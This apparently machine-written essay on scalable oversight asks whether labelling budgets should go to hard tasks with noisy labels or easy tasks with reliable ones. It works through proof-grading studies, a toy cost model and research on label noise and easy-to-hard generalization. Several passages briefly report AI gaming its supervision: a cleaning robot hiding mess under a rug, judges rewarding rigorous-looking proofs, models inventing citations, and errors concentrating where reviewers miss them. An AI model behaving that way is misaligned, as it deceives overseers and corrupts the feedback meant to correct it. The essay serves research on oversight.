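# Should overseers supervise hard tasks badly or easy tasks well?

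## The choice facing an overseer with a limited budget

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving an AI model good feedback on work that the people training it find hard to judge. Modern models learn much of what they do well from somebody marking their answers right or wrong, choosing the better of two replies, or writing out solutions for them to copy. Researchers call these judgments and solutions labels, and the person, team or weaker AI system that supplies them is the overseer. Models can produce far more work than overseers have time to judge. Overseers can spend their limited time on the hard tasks they most want done well, where their labels will often be wrong, or on easier tasks that they can judge reliably but that may teach the model less.

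Suppose a team has 1,000 hours of mathematicians' time and must train a model to judge research-level proofs. Mathematicians need such a model. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In a polemical response, *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) mainly complain that mathematicians' attention is limited and that unexamined proofs will overwhelm it. A reader can accept this point even while finding their verdict on the results too harsh. A program can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, so nobody has to read them for correctness. But putting mathematics into that form takes extra effort, and most kinds of expert work have no such program. The team's proofs are in ordinary mathematical prose, so people have to read them.

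The team could mark whole research proofs, but experts often disagree on the grades. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), several mathematicians graded the same AI-written answers to research-level problems from 0 to 3. Pairs of graders gave the same grade in 56.2% of comparisons and came within one point of each other in 89.6%. First impressions can also be wrong. When OpenAI published its attempts at the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge in early 2026, experts rejected one that had earlier seemed likely to be correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

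Or it could mark undergraduate proofs. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, spent almost exactly this budget. Their 48 experts put in just over 1,000 hours and graded some 1,300 AI-written proofs from upper-undergraduate and early-graduate courses, about 45 minutes apiece, with two experts on a proof where possible. For the reliability of such marks the nearest figure comes from competition problems, most of them at high-school level. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, found that two judges of the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, and estimated from this that each judge errs on about 5% of proofs. (A right-or-wrong verdict is easier to agree on than a four-point grade, so the two studies are not strictly comparable.)

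A third use of the hours is to mark single steps of research proofs. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) marked steps in solutions to olympiad-level problems. This took over 500 hours for 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, or roughly 16 minutes a step and two and a half hours a solution. At that rate, 1,000 hours would cover some 400 solutions. The team should expect to mark fewer research proofs, because these are longer and lack the official solutions that the *Hard2Verify* annotators had.

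### How labels train a model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Pretraining gives it most of its knowledge, including much mathematics, but does not make it consistently read proofs critically. Developers then adjust the model in one of two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to reproduce finished answers to the questions they supply. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, these are scored, and training shifts it toward those that scored well.

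When a question has a short known answer, a program can score a model's attempt by comparing its final answer with the stored one. Much of the open work on mathematical reasoning uses this method, according to Pandit and colleagues. The method, called outcome supervision, fails for most proofs, which have no final answer to compare, and even where there is one, a model can reach it by bad reasoning. Process supervision scores each step instead. With either method, a training run produces far more attempts than experts could read, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on a limited set of expert labels and use it to score the rest. The proof judge in the example could be used this way. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small judge, with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on their marked proofs. It judged proofs with 88.1% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for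 GPT-5, a far larger OpenAI model.

The harm a wrong label does depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the label may be a worked solution a dozen steps long. Its final answer can be wrong even though most of the reasoning is sound, and the model learns the sound reasoning along with the mistake. A reward model often learns from a single judgment with no reasoning attached, and when that judgment is wrong, the model learns nothing useful from it.

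The choice also depends on whether the labels have to teach the model something new or only get it to use what it learned in pretraining. Researchers call the second case elicitation. If pretraining has already given the model a sense of what makes a proof valid, a modest number of labels, perhaps on quite easy proofs, may be enough to get the model to use it. Otherwise, the labels have to teach the model what makes a proof valid.

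### What "hard" means

Writers on oversight use "hard" for tasks that are hard to solve, hard to check, or hard for the model. Tasks that are hard in one sense but not another are more common than one might expect.

Solving is usually harder than checking. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time as an alignment researcher at OpenAI, Jan Leike (2023) based his hopes on this gap. Finding a bug in a large program is difficult, but confirming it is much easier once somebody points to the line and gives an input that triggers it. A spectator can see who won a game of chess without understanding the winner's strategy. Leike also gave exceptions, such as that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He worried that the tasks AI can attempt keep getting harder, without a matching rise in the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate.

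A task can be hard to check for several reasons. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, list several, including the need for special training, the time a problem takes, and disagreement between people of similar expertise about a question that all agree has an answer. They cite physics questions that people who have or are studying for doctorates get wrong up to 40% of the time. How easily people can check a task also depends on the state of the field. Ansh, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, suggests that designing secure cryptography may be just as difficult as AI safety research, and that people can judge cryptography better mainly because more work has gone into it. If so, some very demanding tasks are already easy to supervise, and a model could train on those.

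A task that people find easy can still be hard for a model. Gonzalez and colleagues used problems from roughly the same stage of a mathematics degree, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, produced acceptable proofs for every problem in differential equations and only 27.3% of those in combinatorics. The team in the example may therefore be wrong to think of its undergraduate proofs as uniformly easy. But only the difficulty of checking matters for its budget, so from here on a hard task means one that overseers find hard to judge correctly.

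### Random and systematic error

The team needs to know what share of the labels are wrong and whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

Random errors do not depend on what is in a proof. Dekoninck and colleagues traced most disagreements between their judges to flaws that one judge had overlooked, the kind of slip a tired reader makes on one proof and not on the next. Suppose that experts make only random errors, and pass 80% of sound proofs and 20% of flawed ones. Sound proofs still pass four times as often as flawed ones, so a model trained on enough of these marks can learn to tell them apart. The noise means that the team needs more labels, but with enough of them the resulting judge is no worse.

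Systematic errors differ from random ones because a model can learn the pattern. Schmitt and colleagues examined their graders' disagreements and found that second graders sometimes failed an answer because they did not know that a result it cited exists and applies. They expect less of this from their main graders, who each graded a problem of their own. A team that marks research proofs outside its specialties will make this mistake repeatedly. The model will then learn to mark down proofs that cite results unfamiliar to the graders, and more labels of the same kind will only reinforce the error.

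Weaker AI systems also act as overseers, and their errors can be even more regular. Gonzalez and colleagues compared seven AI judges, all since superseded, with their human experts. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including about three quarters of those the experts had failed, and it gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, still passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Reinforcement learning against such a judge would reward proofs for looking rigorous. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues more generally that optimization pressure leaves a model's mistakes concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

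Marking everything twice helps with random errors, since two people seldom overlook the same slip, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both make. The 5% error rate that Dekoninck and colleagues report comes from solving (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904 for *p*, where the left side is the chance that two judges are both right or both wrong if they err independently. If some kinds of gap fool nearly everyone, pairs of judges agree on the wrong verdict and the true error rate is higher than 5%. This could happen, since *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that annotators' mistakes can be correlated.

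### From a cleaning robot to an either-or

The idea of an oversight budget goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which describes a robot that cleans an office. Its designers care about how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Training therefore has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, and a robot can do well on visible dirt by hiding the mess under the rug. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests several ways to work with limited oversight. The robot might see its true score on only a small fraction of its attempts, perhaps ones it asks about, and learn which of the easier signals predict that score. Overseers might give noisy hints about many decisions instead of careful verdicts on a few. A top-level agent might assign parts of the job to sub-agents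 and reward each for its part.

In that picture, an overseer can reach the true judgment by spending a few hours on the work. Later writers dropped this assumption. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the 2016 definition alongside one that Bowman and colleagues offered in 2022, which concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. With such a system, extra hours may not be enough to reach the right answer. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both the resources needed for frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex work, and the proof-marking team faces both problems.

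In a second talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike, by then at Anthropic, said he preferred to think about supervising AI on hard tasks, where others spoke of supervising an agent smarter than its overseers. The two problems are much the same, but hard tasks are easier to reason about and already exist. He reduced the problem to yes-or-no questions without an answer key, such as whether a statement is true or whether anyone came to harm during an agent's long series of actions. He saw two broad directions. One is to train AI systems that help people evaluate, which is all he means by "scalable oversight", a narrower meaning than usual. The other is to train on tasks that people supervise well and rely on the model to generalize to the rest. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, these remain the leading candidates. The evidence is nearly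 all experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

*Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) compares two ways a weak teacher can supervise, with low-quality supervision on hard tasks or high-quality supervision on the easier subtasks inside them. In supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, supervision on the hard tasks worked better, even when most of the solutions were wrong.

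### What each option bets on

If the team marks whole research proofs, it is betting that training on the right kind of material matters more than getting every mark right, and that its mistakes are mostly random. The bet looks reasonable when the experts know the field and are merely rushed, but poor when they share a blind spot, because the model will then learn it too.

An overseer who marks undergraduate proofs is hoping for easy-to-hard generalization, meaning that a model trained only on easy tasks also does well on hard ones. This is plausible, because an invalid inference is a fault at any level, and Hase and colleagues suppose that even easy examples draw out skills a pretrained model already has. But research proofs also fail in ways that textbook exercises seldom do. Schmitt and colleagues found that models often made up published results to support a flawed answer, and a judge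 trained only on proofs that cite standard theorems has had little practice at catching this.

Marking single steps relies on the assumption that judgments of the parts add up to a judgment of the whole. Step marks do keep information that a single verdict loses. In the study by Pandit and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions right from beginning to end. Marking the other 68 "wrong" would not have shown where they failed. But the steps are not independent, since Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier mistake, so the annotator has to follow the argument up to that step. An argument can also be sound at every step and still prove something slightly different from the theorem.

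The team can split its hours among several approaches. Ansh argues for mixing methods freely. In one suggested mixture, a rater sees a model's critiques of two answers, chooses an answer, and records how confident they are in the choice. The reward model is then trained only on the confident choices. Applied to research proofs, this would keep the hard material and drop the worst labels. However, the proofs on which experts feel confident are likely to be the easier ones, and selecting for confidence does not remove errors the experts don't know they are making.

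## How cost, error rate and carry-over decide what a budget buys

Whether the proof-marking team should mark research proofs or undergraduate ones depends partly on how many hours it has. A small model illustrates why. Its treatment of noise comes from learning theory, but the marking times, error rates and other constants are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### What a noisy label is worth

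Suppose that each label is a yes or a no, and that each has the same chance *p* of being wrong, whatever the proof. A candidate judge with a true error rate of *R* can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the label is right and the judge is wrong, or the label is wrong and the judge is right. The rate of disagreement is therefore

(1 − *p*)*R* + *p*(1 − *R*) = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*R*.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) treats as the central fact about random label errors that the judge with the lowest true error rate still disagrees least with the labels, as long as the share of wrong labels, *p*, is below one half. Enough labels will therefore identify that judge, but the gaps between judges narrow. If 20% of labels are wrong, judges with true error rates of 10% and 20% disagree with them 26% and 32% of the time, so a ten-point gap shrinks to six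 points. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as wide takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels. In general, *n* noisy labels are about as useful as *n*(1 − 2*p*)² clean ones.

The judge's error rate on research proofs is then roughly

floor + *k* / [*n*(1 − 2*p*)²].

The floor is the error that remains however many labels the team buys. For easy labels, it comes from what the model can't learn about research proofs from undergraduate ones, and for hard labels, it comes from the graders' systematic errors, which the model copies. The constant *k* represents how much the model has to learn from labels, and is small if the model already learned most of what it needs in pretraining.

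Suppose an easy label costs 1 unit and is wrong 10% of the time, and a hard label costs 2 units and is wrong 20% of the time. A budget of 1,000 units buys 1,000 easy labels, worth 640 clean ones, or 500 hard labels, worth 180 clean ones. With *k* = 20 and floors of 8% for easy labels and 3% for hard ones, the error rates are as follows.

| Budget | Error rate after easy labels | Error rate after hard labels |
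|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14.3% | 25.2% |
| 1,000 | 11.1% | 14.1% |
| 1,600 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| 4,000 | 8.8% | 5.8% |

Easy labels are the better choice below a budget of about 1,600, and hard labels are better above it. The equivalent of one clean label takes 1.56 units of the budget on easy proofs (1/0.64) and 5.56 on hard ones (2/0.36). The crossover is *k* times the difference between these two amounts, divided by the difference between the floors: 20 × 4 / 0.05 = 1,600.

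The crossover depends heavily on the inputs. If experts get 30% of the hard labels wrong instead of 20%, it rises to about 4,400. If easy training carries over better, so that its floor is 5%, the crossover is about 4,000, and with a floor of 3% or less, easy labels are the better choice at every budget. A smaller *k* lowers the crossover. A model that needs half as much teaching reaches it at half the budget, because easy labels soon stop improving the model.

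Hard labels probably take more than twice as long as easy ones. Marking took two and a half hours in Pandit and colleagues and 45 minutes in Gonzalez and colleagues, which implies a ratio of about 3.3. If nothing else changes, hard labels then become the better choice only above about 2,300 hours, so a team with 1,000 hours should mark undergraduate proofs. But this answer depends on two floors that are guesses.

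Mixing the two kinds of label generally still leaves an error floor, according to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), which considers training data from a different setting alongside weak labels from the setting of interest. Both sources are biased, and a mix of them does not usually converge on the right answer as the data grow, though it may have a lower error rate than either source alone.

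### Paying for a second opinion

Having several people mark each proof and taking the majority verdict reduces labelling errors, but it can also reduce the total value of the labels a budget buys. If three experts each err independently on 20% of research proofs, the majority is wrong with probability 3(0.2)²(0.8) + (0.2)³, or 10.4%, so voting nearly halves the error rate. But the 500 hard labels then cover only 167 proofs, and the majority verdicts are worth about 105 clean labels, compared with 180 for single marks on 500 proofs. Voting also doesn't correct mistakes that the experts share.

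The same formula favours three votes over one when preparing an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it once. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) tested this kind of trade-off on 12 datasets, flipping the true labels at random to imitate careless labellers. When labellers were right 60% of the time and an item cost three times as much as a label, using the majority of five labels per item beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other. For the proof-marking team, a model can write the proofs at little cost, and nearly all the expense is in reading them. A second expert has to read the whole proof again, so on this account the team should mark each proof once.

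One result from Sheng and colleagues does not fit the model, however. Even when new items were free, relabelling old ones sometimes worked better. In a task of telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, with labels 60% accurate, adding more labels to the same 100 examples beat labelling new ones, in a comparison that ran to about 5,000 labels. By the formula, 5,000 single labels are worth 200 clean ones, but relabelling 100 mushrooms can produce at most 100 clean labels. The likely reason for the mismatch is that the study used decision trees, which can add a special rule to fit an individual wrong label, whereas the formula assumes a learner that averages errors away. With labels 80% accurate and 50 starting examples, labelling new mushrooms worked better.

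A better training method can also remove the need to label each example more than once. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) first train a model on the raw labels, then estimate each worker's reliability from how often the worker agrees with the model, and train again with more weight on reliable workers' labels. In one test on small photographs in ten categories, only a fifth of the simulated workers knew the answers and the rest guessed. At the same total cost, an older method of estimating reliability did better with five labels per image than with one, but Khetan and colleagues' method did best with one label each on as many images as possible. They found the same with real annotators on a set of everyday scenes. Their theory supports single labelling when workers are at least 82.5% accurate, but in the experiments it was best at much lower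 accuracy too.

Repeated labelling is more useful when it is selective. Sheng and colleagues gave every item three labels, then bought more only where the existing labels were in doubt and a trained model's prediction was also uncertain. Accuracy averaged 79.5% over the 12 datasets and the course of the purchases, compared with 73.7% when every item received extra labels in turn. Choosing items simply because their labels were mixed worked badly. When labellers are only 60% accurate, an item's labels stay mixed even after there are enough to settle the answer, so the money kept going to the same few items.

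Recent work has turned this into formal purchasing rules. *Minority Reports* (2025) sets out how many repeats to buy, and which to skip, to keep label errors within a chosen tolerance. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a method that accounts for each source's price and sends an item to an expensive expert only when the cheap sources are too uncertain. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) shows how to divide a fixed budget between types of human judgment to make the resulting statistical estimate as precise as possible. All of these could save the team money by reducing noise, the second term of the formula, but they don't measure how well undergraduate proofs prepare a judge for research.

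### Cheap labels first, then good ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024) ran the closest experimental counterpart to the budget model in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10, and asked how to spend a fixed budget. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests of reading comprehension, common sense and school science. A model with half a billion parameters supplied the weak labels. The researchers then trained a stronger model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, first on weak labels and afterwards on correct ones.

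The best plan changed with the budget. It was best to buy only weak labels up to $64, a mix of weak and correct labels between $256 and about $1,000, and only correct labels from $1,024 upward. Accuracy under the best plan rose from 70% at $65 to 77% at $257, 82% at $1,025 and 87% at $4,097. At $257, nine in ten labels were weak, but they took up only about half of the money because they were so cheap. The pattern did not depend much on the exact price of weak labels.

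This is good evidence that floors matter. If the weak labels had contained only random errors, whichever kind of label offered more clean-label equivalents per dollar would have won at every budget. A switch from one kind to the other makes sense if a model learns quickly from weak labels at first and then has nothing left to learn from them, which is how Mallen and Belrose explain it. The simple model misses their middle regime because it assumes the team buys only one kind of label. A team can instead use cheap labels for the rough training and save some expert hours for what those labels get wrong.

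Using the expensive labels on the examples about which the partly trained model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257, but made no difference at $1,025. This method also requires the experts to wait for the first stage of training to finish. Putting two worked examples in the prompt during training raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65, even though the examples carried weak labels. The examples probably helped the model apply the relevant abilities it already had, since two examples could hardly have taught it a new subject.

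Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, 256 correct examples drew out most of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 knew, while even 1,024 did not reliably do this for the 8-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's training service accepted, although earlier training by OpenAI may have made the exam especially easy for it. In the budget model, *k* shrinks as models improve. Current models are far stronger than these, so on subjects they already know, a modest number of very good labels may be the best use of even a small budget.

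How much of this transfers to research proofs is less clear. Both kinds of label in these experiments covered the same tasks, so the study compares good and bad labels but says nothing about easy and hard material. Mallen and Belrose leave easy-to-hard generalization to future work, and doubt how closely their tests resemble problems that challenge human experts. (Hase and colleagues did vary the cost and noise of hard data, and found that easy data can be the better buy.)

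### Does noise hurt easy tasks more?

The model applies the same discount for noise to easy and hard proofs, but Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, found that noise did more damage on easier tasks. They trained various image classifiers on half of a dataset and used them to label the other half. Like people, the classifiers made more mistakes on confusing images. New models then learned from these labels. With clean labels, a model could tell cats from dogs with 97.8% accuracy and detect cancer in tissue scans with 87.7%. As the labels got worse, accuracy fell faster on cats and dogs than on the scans. Accuracy also fell faster on the easier sets when they compared three sets of 20 image categories, on which clean labels gave accuracies of 79.9%, 65.2% and 55.4%. Gu and colleagues suggest that the categories in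 a hard task already overlap, so a few wrong labels make less difference.

If this held for proofs, it would weaken the case for easy labels, whose main advantage is reliability. A 10% error rate on undergraduate proofs would then do more harm than it seems to. But "easy" here means easy for the model, and each model was tested on the same task it was trained on. The loss was also measured in percentage points, and a model that starts at 55% has fewer to lose than one that starts at 80%.

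More recent results on language models point the other way. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models lost accuracy gradually as more random errors were added to their training preferences. With half of the labels replaced by arbitrary ones, they still scored 75.7% on one standard test, where guessing gives about 50%. They lost little accuracy on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult conversations, where the better reply is harder to identify. Pretraining may explain the difference. A language model has probably learned to recognise dangerous replies before preference training begins, and a few wrong labels do not undo that. Gu and colleagues found something similar with images. Pretraining on ordinary photographs protected models against label noise on pictures of cats and dogs, but it did not improve accuracy on tissue scans, which look nothing like those photographs.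 Noise therefore probably does the least harm to a modern proof judge on the kinds of proof it already partly understands, which are more likely to be the easy ones.

### Where the model misleads

The least realistic assumption is that every proof has the same chance of a wrong label. An average error rate of 20% could come from random slips or from a fifth of proofs that every expert gets wrong. Diochnos describes an intermediate case, Massart noise, where the error rate varies from item to item but always stays below one half. Learning can still succeed under Massart noise, but the number of labels needed depends on how close the highest error rates are to one half. On proofs that most experts would misjudge, more marks teach the model the wrong answer, so these errors belong in the floor even if they first looked like noise.

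Human preference data are uneven in this way. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that people agree when a reply plainly breaks the user's instructions, but reasonably differ when choosing between a practical reply and an empathetic one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 39% in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of 321,600 comparisons between chatbot replies. If these errors were spread evenly, the whole set would be worth fewer than 16,000 clean comparisons.

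That figure may be much too low. *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* (Ahfock and McLachlan, 2021) shows that errors can be nearly harmless when they arise only because an item is ambiguous. If an item with certain features belongs to the first category 70% of the time, and 70% of labellers put it there, their labels carry as much statistical information as the true ones. Several such sets of labels can carry more, because the split among labellers shows how close the case is. But Gu and colleagues found that on yes-or-no image tasks, their simulated raters' mistakes, which cluster around the close cases, usually did more damage than the same number of randomly flipped labels. The two findings are compatible because Ahfock and McLachlan's labellers split in proportion to the real odds, while the simulated raters are trained classifiers, which give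 their best guess every time and can favour the same answer across a whole group of similar images.

The same distinction helps explain two large experiments on reward models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels, but the relationship between scale and performance kept the same general shape, with a slightly looser fit. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added 12 million uncurated preference pairs to its training data, and the resulting model did no better than the one it started from. Random errors alone should not produce such a plateau unless the model had little left to learn. Correcting or discarding bad pairs did help, which suggests that the extra data had its own error floor.

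The floor depends on the model being trained as well as on the supervisor's systematic errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that learn by a simple linear rule and can therefore reproduce only some patterns of error. In their example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 after learning from one group and 6 after learning from the other. The student does worse when it can represent the supervisors' largest mistakes. A more capable model can represent more mistakes, so a floor measured on a small judge may be too low for a large one.

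The crossover also depends on the shape of the curve. Dividing *k* by the number of clean-label equivalents is reasonable if some version of the judge could mark every proof correctly, and Diochnos reports bounds of this form for that case. Otherwise, error may fall only with the square root of that number. Redrawing the curve on that basis, with the same 11.1% error for easy labels at a budget of 1,000, lowers the crossover from 1,600 to about 300. The model is therefore too imprecise for choosing a budget to the nearest hundred hours.

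To get real numbers, a team has to train small judges on both kinds of proof and test them on research proofs with trustworthy marks. Li and Cai prove that no number of unlabelled examples is enough, in general, to identify the best supervisors for a student, but that a limited number of clean labels can be. If the team only wants to know which of two judges is better, it should mark more proofs once each rather than fewer proofs several times, as *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves for noisy yes-or-no labels. Measuring a floor takes more time. Carefully marking 100 research proofs, at two and a half hours each, would take a quarter of the team's 1,000 hours and measure an error rate of 8% only to within about five percentage points either way.

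## Training only on easy tasks with reliable labels

The budget model left open how much a judge loses by never training on research proofs. Hase and colleagues measured the same kind of loss on exam and trivia questions by training a model on either easy or hard questions and testing it on hard ones. Easy training usually brought at least 70% of the improvement that hard training did. Later studies found that much less of the improvement carried over to hard questions, partly because they defined difficulty differently and partly because they used different comparisons for their trained models.

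### Deciding which questions are hard

Hase and colleagues used four public question sets. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from American schools, for grades 3 to 8. They took high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science from MMLU. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require several facts, and GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren.

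No one measure of difficulty suited all of these, so they used seven. Six reflect what people find hard: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking involved (from remembering to evaluating), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. For the seventh, they recorded how much probability several models with about 7 billion parameters gave to the correct answer, in most cases after training the models on increasing amounts of data. The measures agreed only weakly on which questions were hardest, but by nearly all of them, models were less accurate on harder questions.

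The researchers then left out the middle of each dataset's difficulty range. In ARC, easy questions came from grades 3 to 5 and hard ones from grade 8. In MMLU, easy questions were at high-school level and hard ones at college level. In GSM8K, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones took six to eleven.

### How much of the gap easy training closed

Most of the experiments used the base version of Llama-2-70b, a 2023 model from Meta. A base model has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. The researchers supervised it in three ways: putting ten solved examples in the prompt (eight for trivia and arithmetic), which leaves the model unchanged; training a simple classifier on the model's internal activations; and fine-tuning a small set of added parameters. The classifier and the fine-tuning used 160 examples, because there were only 603 college questions and the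 researchers needed most of them for testing.

They reported the results as the Supervision Gap Recovered:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised).

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions: one after training on easy questions, one after training on hard questions, and one with no training. If a model scores 50% with no training, 57% after easy training and 60% after hard training, then easy training has recovered 7 of the 10 points gained from hard training, or 70%.

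With solved examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70b recovered 96% to 100% of the gap on ARC, depending on the measure of difficulty. It recovered 97% on MMLU, 79% on GSM8K and 72% on StrategyQA. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 also recovered nearly all of the gap on MMLU.

These figures are strong evidence for school science but weaker evidence for other kinds of question. On ARC's science questions, with difficulty set by school grade, the 95% confidence interval is ten points either way. It is 59 points either way on MMLU and 93 on StrategyQA, which is wide enough to include no recovery at all. The intervals are narrower when the test covers questions of every difficulty. The estimates are then 100% on MMLU, give or take 27 points, and 87% on StrategyQA, give or take 32.

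Recovery fell when the training questions were much easier than the test. On college science questions, Llama-2-70b recovered 74% of the gap between no examples and college examples when its prompt contained 8th-grade ARC questions, but only 57% with 3rd-grade ones. The loss in accuracy was probably small. On MMLU questions of both levels, the model scored 48.3% with no examples and 56.8% with ten chosen at random, a gap of 8.5 points. If the gap on college questions was about the same, replacing college examples with 3rd-grade ones lowered accuracy by less than four points. That would explain why *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (Hase, 2024), a summary for general readers, describes college scores after 3rd-grade training as almost as good as those after college training.

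The gap on GSM8K was much larger, from 4.8% with no solved examples to 56.2% with eight. Some of this gap may have little to do with arithmetic, because a base model that has seen no examples may not write out its solution or give its answer in the expected form. Easy examples can show it how to do this just as well as hard ones can.

### When hard labels cost more or contain more errors

These comparisons gave easy and hard training the same number of correct labels. Hase and colleagues also ran two tests closer to an overseer's real choice. In one, they assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, and trained classifiers on between 10 and 320 examples. For the same money, easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. They based the two-to-one ratio on MMLU having about twice as many high-school questions as college ones, which is only a rough guide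 to cost.

In the other test, hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones. On MMLU, easy data became the better choice once about 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. Error rates this high are realistic. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts correctly answer 89.8% of MMLU questions and at most 72% of those in GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions.

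The two tests used nearly the same assumptions as the budget model but applied them separately. The proof-marking team faces both disadvantages of hard labels at once, so easy labels should be more attractive than either test suggests. Hase and colleagues also introduced the labelling errors themselves, so their experiment did not include misconceptions that a whole field of experts shares. Such misconceptions would count further against hard labels.

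### Difficulty estimated from models' answers

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They suspected that human judgments of difficulty had muddled earlier research, so they estimated difficulty only from how models had answered. Their method was item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare exam questions and students. In the version they chose, the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

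1 / (1 + e^(βᵢ − θⱼ)),

where θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance rises to 73%, and at two units to 88%. A fitting procedure searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best explain a large table of right and wrong answers.

Kordi and colleagues took those answers from a public leaderboard with results for more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. These were ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU), BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks), the hardest competition problems in MATH, and MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries). The difficulty ranking hardly changed when they used only a quarter of the models. It also held for newer models that they hadn't used to estimate difficulty, whose accuracy fell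 steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest.

They sorted each benchmark by difficulty and cut it into ten equal bins. They then fine-tuned a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and subtracted the score it had before training. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

Training helped most on bins of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank with distance. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on other easy bins but much worse on bins from about the middle of the difficulty range upward. Models sometimes did worse on distant bins than they had before training, whether those bins were harder or easier than the training data. On BBH, for example, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. Training on ARC, however, made almost no difference on any bin, and on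 GSM8K the gains spread moderately well in models from Alibaba's Qwen family but hardly at all in Llama models.

The study also found that difficulty for humans is a poor match for difficulty for models. In GSM8K, problems with more reasoning steps tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of 0.49, but in MATH the correlation was slightly negative. One of the hardest ARC questions for models was written for 3rd-graders and is about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. A postgraduate question about depositing thin films with pulses of plasma was among the easiest for models in its set.

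In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) had also found that models improved most on problems close in difficulty to those they were trained on. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K and on mathematics competition problems, and a small model already trained on chess notation on chess puzzles. They estimated difficulty from the share of students who had solved each competition problem, from players' ratings for the chess puzzles, and from the answers of thousands of models for GSM8K. They trained a model on each of seven difficulty bins and compared it with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen problems.

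Models did best when the training problems matched the test problems in difficulty. This pattern held over a wider range of difficulties in chess. On GSM8K, the benefit of matching shrank as the problems got harder. On both mathematics sets, models trained on harder problems did much worse than those trained on a mixture of difficulties, so the harder problems were poor training material even though their labels were correct.

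### Can a model do hard tasks and fail easy ones?

An overseer might hope to avoid the problem by training a model on hard tasks and assuming that it will then be able to do easy ones too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, using pairs of questions in which the hard one requires everything the easy one does and something more. One easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are.

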